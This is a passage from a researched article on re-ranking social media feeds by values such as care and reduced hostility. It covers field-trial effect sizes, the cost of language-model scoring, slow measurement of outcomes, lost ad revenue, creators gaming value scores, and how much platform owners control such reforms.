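The effect on feelings about the other party shrinks as the tests get more realistic, from about 5 degrees on a website full of politics, to 2 on X, to less than 1 across three platforms. This is probably partly because the feeds in the more realistic tests changed less of what people read. In the largest trial, the typical Facebook user among the participants spent under three minutes a day on the site in the monitored browser before the feeds changed, so reordering those posts was unlikely to change anyone's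 politics much.

### Whether a whole platform would see more

Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted one of their feeds for everyone. They give three reasons, some better supported than others.

The extension didn't work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Participants had to do at least 30% of their social media use on a computer, so the platforms' ordinary ranking still controlled up to 70% of what they saw. If the effect grows in proportion to the share of the feed that changes, re-ranking the whole feed would multiply the result by at most 3.3, to about 0.09 standard deviations, or nearly 5 degrees of the 40-degree gap. The true multiple would be lower, because many participants did more than 30% of their use on a computer.

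Making one person less polarized would plausibly improve other people's feeds slightly, because less polarized people share less polarizing material. But the starting effect is small, and even if each reduction led to another half as large, the total would only be double the starting effect.

The largest unknown is how people who write posts would respond. Some political parties said Facebook's 2018 ranking had made them more negative, and a feed that rewards respect and reasoning might make them less so.

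But writers adapt to the score, which doesn't always match the quality it is supposed to measure. If the team had kept its nuance classifier, politicians would have learned to write longer posts once the ranking was used across a whole platform. *Uprank Bridging* gives points for personal stories, and a moving personal story about a crime by an immigrant can make readers more hostile than an insult would. The version that also penalises fearmongering and scapegoating partly guards against this, as long as the classifiers can detect skilful examples.

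Other differences between the trial and a whole platform suggest smaller effects. Piccardi and colleagues admitted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, which excluded about a quarter of those they screened. A platform would have to include them, and demoting hostile political posts can hardly change someone who never sees any. It is still reasonable to guess that the effect would be larger across a whole platform than in the trial, but nobody has evidence for a particular number.

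### The people who took part

About 255,000 people took the screening survey for the largest trial, and 9,386 made it into the final sample. Participants used Chrome on a computer, agreed to let researchers record their feeds, and kept the extension installed for at least a week. About 62% were Democrats or leaned Democratic. The comparison between feeds can still be fair because participants were assigned to them at random, but these people may not respond as a teenager using a phone would.

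Many of them also stopped answering. The January survey received 3,739 responses, though the researchers had planned for up to 12,000, and only 53% of the sample completed either of the later surveys. These losses would bias the comparison if the people most annoyed by an altered feed were more likely to quit. The researchers found no sign of this, since response rates were nearly identical in every group. The rule that people had to keep the extension for a week couldn't have caused this bias either, because everyone had their ordinary ranking for at least the first two weeks.

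The evidence is weaker for Facebook and Reddit than for X. When Stray and colleagues excluded everyone who had used X before the feeds changed, the effect on polarization fell to 0.015 standard deviations and was no longer statistically significant. That analysis had about half as much data, so it doesn't show that re-ranking doesn't work on Facebook and Reddit. But apart from this trial, the main field evidence that re-ranking reduces hostility also comes from X.

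Both field experiments took place in the United States around the 2024 election. Piccardi's spanned the attempted assassination of Donald Trump and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the race. Feeds were unusually hostile at the time, so re-ranking had more hostility to remove, which could have enlarged the effects. Beckwith's *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes* quotes a commentary in which Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker warn that "What is true of Facebook might not be true of TikTok". Results could differ just as much in a quieter year or in a country with many parties.

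### Warmer feelings and democracy

Affective polarization gets so much attention partly because people fear that voters who despise the other party might excuse cheating or violence by their own. Stray and colleagues cite research that supports this fear, but acknowledge that other scholars find little connection between disliking opponents and supporting undemocratic behaviour.

Their own results give some support to the sceptics. The altered feeds made people slightly less polarized, but the estimated effect on support for partisan violence was a statistically insignificant increase of 0.020 standard deviations. The margin of error includes a reduction of at most about 0.015, so any reduction in support for violence was even smaller than the reduction in polarization.

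Jia and colleagues found the same pattern on their mock website. None of the feeds changed support for undemocratic practices, such as refusing to accept a lost election or closing polling stations in the other party's areas. Average support was already low, at about 16 out of 100, and views like these are probably harder to shift in seven minutes than a thermometer rating.

Someone who wants less contempt between neighbours can value warmer feelings for their own sake, whether or not they reduce support for violence. But the polarization index can improve without feelings getting warmer, because a person who comes to dislike their own party as much as the other counts as less polarized.

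## What stops platforms from changing

Researchers have re-ranked feeds for a few thousand volunteers at a time. To re-rank everyone's feed, a platform would have to change its own ranking, and companies have several reasons not to. The cost of computing is a weaker reason than it seems. Lost revenue is a stronger one, though probably less so for ranking politically hostile posts lower than for doing the same to toxic posts in general.

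### The cost of reading every post

Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Suppose a platform receives 500 million posts a day, the model processes 500 tokens for each post (including the model's instructions), and a million tokens cost 10 cents. Suppose also that 250 million people open the feed each day and the software gathers 1,500 candidate posts for each person.

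| What the model reads | Tokens a day | Cost a day |
|---|---|---|
| Every post, once | 250 billion | $25,000 |
| The 50 best candidates, separately for each user | 6.25 trillion | $625,000 |
| All 1,500 candidates, separately for each user | 187.5 trillion | $18.75 million |

The first option costs about $9 million a year and the last about $6.8 billion. Value ranking can use the first option because a post's value scores are the same for every reader.

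The figure of 500 million posts a day is probably too high for X. In 2023 the company reported 100 million original posts a day, 100 million replies, and 300 million quotes and reposts, according to Social Media Today. Plain reposts contain nothing new to read, so scoring the original posts and replies would cost $10,000 a day, and scoring the quotes would add to that. The estimate of tokens per post, however, may be too low. A prompt that defines 19 values and gives worked examples could run to thousands of tokens, and video uses many more tokens than text. But even at 5,000 tokens per post, reading all 500 million once would cost $250,000 a day.

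A better model might cost a hundred times as much per token, which would raise the original $25,000 to $2.5 million. A platform could avoid most of that cost by having the expensive model score a sample of a million posts, for a one-time cost of $5,000, and training a small model to reproduce the scores. The small model would repeat the large one's mistakes and probably add some of its own, especially in dialects and languages that were rare in the sample. This would make audits more important, and the platform could pay for them with some of the money it saved on computing.

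X already does a lot of this reading. Musk said in October 2025 that Grok would "literally read every post and watch every video", more than 100 million a day by his estimate. The guide to the May 2026 code from xAI describes a service called Grox that sorts posts into categories and checks them for spam and rule violations. According to YouMind's *I Ran X's Open-Source Algorithm and Found 7 Variables Creators Can Control*, a marketing page for people who post professionally, Grox also gives each new post a quality score from 0 to 1 and a "slop" score from 1 to 3. If a model is already reading every post, having it produce 19 more numbers would cost fairly little more.

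Cost is a more serious obstacle for the personal agents that Lazar and colleagues propose, because each agent reads posts according to one user's instructions. Under the same assumptions, reading all 1,500 candidates would cost 7.5 cents per user per day, or about $27 a year. Reading only the 50 best would cost about 91 cents a year, but another system would have to choose those 50.

Delay is mostly a problem for people who re-rank feeds from outside the platform. The extension that Piccardi and colleagues used on X added about three seconds when someone first opened the feed, because it had to send the posts to a separate server and wait for a model to score them. A platform can score a post when its author publishes it, so the score is ready before anyone opens the feed.

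### Good effects are slow to measure

Engineers find out within seconds whether someone liked a post, but may need months to learn whether a new ranking made people trust one another more. Cunningham and colleagues report from their workshop with platform staff that companies typically decide whether to launch a change after testing it for one or two weeks. The companies then judge teams over six to twelve months by comparing users who got the changes with a group that never did.

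Broad outcomes such as well-being and polarization typically move by less than 0.05 standard deviations in one to six months. A survey needs about 17,000 answers in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.03 standard deviations. A large platform can collect that many but may still learn nothing useful. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its new "meaningful social interactions" ranking and found no difference in general well-being between people who had the ranking and a group that had gone six months without it.

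This makes it easy to do harm in small steps. Suppose a team launches ten changes in a year, and each raises engagement by an easily measured 0.3% but lowers trust by 0.01 standard deviations. Detecting a loss that small would take more than 150,000 survey answers in each group, so every change would probably pass its test. By the end of the year, trust would be down by 0.1 standard deviations, and no single launch would account for the drop.

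Value scores are available sooner than likes, because a model can score a post before anyone sees it. But a team could raise the average "caring" score of posts in the feed by 20% in a week, and be praised for it, without knowing whether any reader was better off.

Companies therefore look for signals they can measure quickly that predict long-term results. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual posts in their ranking. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by its predictions of whether people would say a post was "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12%. In 2022 Facebook used taps on the small X that hides a post to predict what each person would dislike. This reduced "viral inflammatory content" by 8% to 10%, though people use such negative controls only about 0.5% as often as positive reactions.

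Workshop participants also said that some surveys predict long-term retention, but in 2024 Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this. Researchers at Meta have since published some in *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). They showed people a video and asked how likely they were to come back to the platform for more posts like it. Answers from 63,708 people in 18 countries helped predict who returned the next day. Answers to two more familiar questions, whether the video was worth their time and whether it matched their interests, did not.

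The team then trained a simple model to predict everyone else's answers. If the predicted chance of a favourable answer was above 76%, the video's ranking score got a fixed boost. Below 38%, it got a penalty that grew as the chance fell. The penalty was a blunt tool, because the team chose the lower cutoff so that about 60% of the videos below it would be ones the viewer really didn't want more of. But a live test of 14 days produced these changes:

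| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.03% |
| Like rate | +0.17% |
| Reported content | −1.36% |
| Negative feedback | −1.53% |
| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6% |

(The paper calls these percentage points, but a count such as sessions per user can only change by a percentage.)

The gain in sessions is one extra visit in about 3,300, with a margin of error nearly as large as the gain. Still, people reported fewer posts and came back slightly more, so better evidence of what users want can serve both them and the company. The 2026 version of the paper describes the retention results as "short-horizon". The survey question is also only about the viewer, so someone who enjoys watching other people get humiliated can truthfully answer that they are very likely to return for more.

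### What a platform loses by hiding toxic posts

The best estimate of the cost comes from the experiment in which Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts and comments from users for six weeks. Those users saw 2.3 fewer ads a day on Facebook (a 27% drop) and 0.5 fewer on Twitter (6%). Platforms make more money when users view or click on more ads, as one of the researchers explains in ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025).

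The loss on Facebook would be about 1.5 cents per person per day, or $5.60 a year, at the 2022 price of $6.72 per thousand ad views. A platform with 100 million users like these would lose more than half a billion dollars a year, many times the cost of having a model read the posts. It would have to raise ad prices by 37% to break even.

The participants were heavy desktop users, so the loss might be smaller among people in general. A platform could also replace the hidden posts with others, which the extension didn't do. But the mix of topics in people's feeds hardly changed, so the loss wasn't just from missing political news. People also posted less from their phones, at least on Twitter, so they don't seem to have moved from the computer to the app.

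There is little sign that advertisers would pay 37% more to appear in a cleaner feed, though they might pay somewhat more. Many complained about the safety of their brands after Musk bought Twitter in 2022. The average price of a thousand ad views there fell from $1.75 in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023, but rose to $2.23 in 2024, higher than before he arrived. Other things affected those prices too, so Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues treat them only as anecdotal evidence that advertisers care less about this than people hope.

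A company that acts alone can also lose users' time to its competitors. The same participants spent 1.8 more minutes a day, an increase of 22%, on 38 related websites where the extension hid nothing, and most of the extra time went to other social media such as Reddit. A rule for every company would reduce this problem, which is presumably why part of Meta's settlement with the states depends on TikTok and YouTube accepting similar restrictions.

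Losing users can also make a reform look more effective than it is. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports on a large experiment with the algorithm of a TikTok-like video platform in India. People shared fewer toxic posts, but mainly because they looked at fewer posts of any kind. Some may have found toxic posts elsewhere.

Six weeks is too short to show the effect on retention. Facebook's two-year test suggests that demoting clickbait eventually makes up for its initial losses. But according to Cunningham, demoting abuse and hate speech often lowers retention, so a company can't count on recovering the losses from every change by waiting.

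Political hostility may be easier to reduce without losing engagement. In an exploratory analysis, Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile ones got no more than moderate ones. If that holds widely, a platform could replace an insult about the other party with a calmer political post and lose very little engagement. The six-month trial by Stray and colleagues is also encouraging, since time spent fell a little on Facebook and Reddit but rose on X.

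Dropping engagement from the ranking would reduce use far more than adding a value score. Cunningham and colleagues cite tests in which a mostly chronological feed cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. At Twitter, a group that had been without the ranked feed for years saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Any company that tries value ranking will probably keep predicted engagement as the largest part of the score.

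### Why a cheap improvement might go unused

It seems odd that a platform wouldn't make its feed less hostile if it could do so without losing anything. Ignorance is a poor explanation. *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement*, a Tech Policy Press interview about the workshop paper, suggests that the companies are well aware that engagement often trades off against quality, and that they have good people working on the problem and already have some solutions.

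One likely reason is that even when a trial finds no significant effect on engagement, companies have good reason to worry about losses it was too small to detect. In the part of Piccardi's experiment that reduced hostile posts, people liked 4.15% of the posts they saw, compared with 4.96% in the control group. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so the draft reported no effect on likes. But it is a drop of 16%, and a trial of 727 people can't rule out that it was real. Meta's researchers counted a much smaller change, a 0.17% rise in the like rate, as a success.

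A large platform could settle the question with its own test in a few weeks, but only if someone inside the company wants the answer. The Knight-Georgetown Institute says performance targets at many companies depend on engagement. At those companies, an engineer who spends six months making the feed kinder while engagement stays flat may have nothing to show at the next performance review. The project would also need codebooks, ratings from people in many countries and regular audits, which estimates of computing costs leave out. Politicians whose posts lost reach would accuse the company of bias.

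Companies' statements about the trade-off are not very reliable. DiResta and Kramer write that Meta has claimed for years that making its apps much safer and less toxic would break its products, but that it then agreed to new features for teenagers when nearly all the state attorneys general were suing it. In a separate case brought by Tennessee, the executive responsible for Instagram's algorithm testified that Meta's efforts to protect children also protect its profits, according to Law360's *Instagram Algorithm Czar Tells Jury Safety Helps Profits*. The testimony was part of Meta's defence, so the company had a motive to make that claim. But if safety does help profits, the case for leaving cheap improvements unused is even weaker.

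### Writing for the score

Once a value score affects who gets read, people will write for it. In May 2026, X published code that described its quality score. YouMind already has a page telling creators that 0.4 is "the invisible line of life and death" and promising them seven variables they can control. The advice may be wrong, but creators evidently want it.

Suppose a feed rewards posts that express care, and a company wants to sell a useless supplement. An advert that says "Buy now, 40% off" would score close to 0 out of 6. The company could instead write, "I lost my mother to this illness, and I'd give anything to spare your family the same pain," and add a link. A model could reasonably give that a 5, because the words do express care. With no information about the author, it couldn't detect that forty other accounts had told the same story that week.

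Sellers can raise a post's score without understanding how the score works, by having a language model write ten versions, scoring each with a copy of the classifier and publishing the one that scores highest. If rewording typically moves the score up or down by half a point without changing how caring the post is, the highest-scoring of ten versions will gain about three-quarters of a point on average. Publishing the classifier lets outsiders check the ranking, but it also makes the ranking easier to exploit this way.

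Platforms already use several defences against this sort of thing, and some would carry over:

- **Caps.** If caring counts only up to 3 points, a post that scores 6 gains nothing from the rest. Most sincere posts would lose little. Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms limit signals from blocks and reports in a similar way, because people use those strategically.
- **Trust scores for accounts.** Platforms use these to spot organised groups. A new account that posts the same story as forty others could get no credit for its values. So could an honest newcomer, which is the main drawback.
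- **Random surveys.** Sellers can choose what to write but can't choose which readers the platform asks about it. If the average caring score keeps rising while readers' own ratings of the posts don't, writers are probably gaming the score.

The third is the most useful for a platform that has just started, because it reveals problems nobody predicted. It would need new surveys every few months, since writers will adapt to each correction too.

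Supporters of value ranking want people to adapt their posts to it in some ways. If a politician drops the insults only to reach more people, readers still see fewer insults. Insincere compassion is mostly not worth having, so a score that penalises hostility seems safer than one that rewards caring. Hostile writers can still turn to sarcasm and coded words, so the penalty would catch the least subtle ones first.

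### What outsiders can change

Researchers can test a new ranking without a company's permission, but only after the platform has selected which posts to serve. The extension in Stray's trial intercepted the top 30 to 50 posts each time a platform served a feed. Suppose X has gathered 2,000 candidate posts for a user, and 100 of them (5%) strongly express humility. A random 50 of the candidates would include only two or three of those posts, and 50 chosen for predicted engagement might include none.

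Such tools also work mainly on desktop computers. Piccardi and colleagues had to ask people to use X every day and only through its website, which few would keep doing for long. The tools are hard to build, too. In an April 2026 lecture on the trial by Stray and colleagues, team member Ceren Budak described the engineering effort behind the content filters and the difficulty of coordinating so many institutions and platforms. A redesign of one website could still break the system.

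Bluesky removes much of this problem by letting outsiders build whole feeds. Northwestern University (2026) describes an eight-week experiment there with 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans. Participants got a feed ranked by predicted engagement, a chronological feed, or a feed designed to limit the influence of extreme users by ranking lower both toxic posts and posts from people who post constantly. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content without reducing participants' enjoyment of the platform.

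Bluesky's users chose a much smaller network than Facebook or X, and they may want different things from a feed. Users enjoying a feed also isn't the same as the feed earning advertising revenue. But the researchers built a feed from scratch without secret data or a special partnership, which shows that the company decides whether to allow access.

### Reforms that depend on the owner

A company that adopts a better ranking can just as easily drop it. In 2023 Musk pledged to keep X's published code up to date, but X didn't do so, according to Social Media Today. In 2026 he promised to publish every four weeks, but the first major update took sixteen weeks.

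A value score would be especially easy to lose at X. Musk said in October 2025 that the company was aiming to delete "all heuristics", meaning hand-written rules, within four to six weeks. xAI's guide later said that X had removed most of them. The August code still contains several, including rules that discount repeated posts by one author and help small accounts. A rule that favours caring would be one more heuristic. An owner who wanted the model to learn everything from users' reactions could remove it by setting a single weight to zero, and few users would notice.

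Some reforms do last. Community Notes survived Musk's takeover and grew. Unlike a weight in a formula, it was visible to users, had thousands of volunteers who would object if it vanished, and appealed to the new owner. A ranking based on values that users set with sliders might gain some of the same protection, because people would notice if the sliders stopped working.

Legal commitments are also harder to drop, but none is likely to make an American platform rank by particular values. The owners will therefore probably still decide whether to adopt value ranking and whether to keep it.
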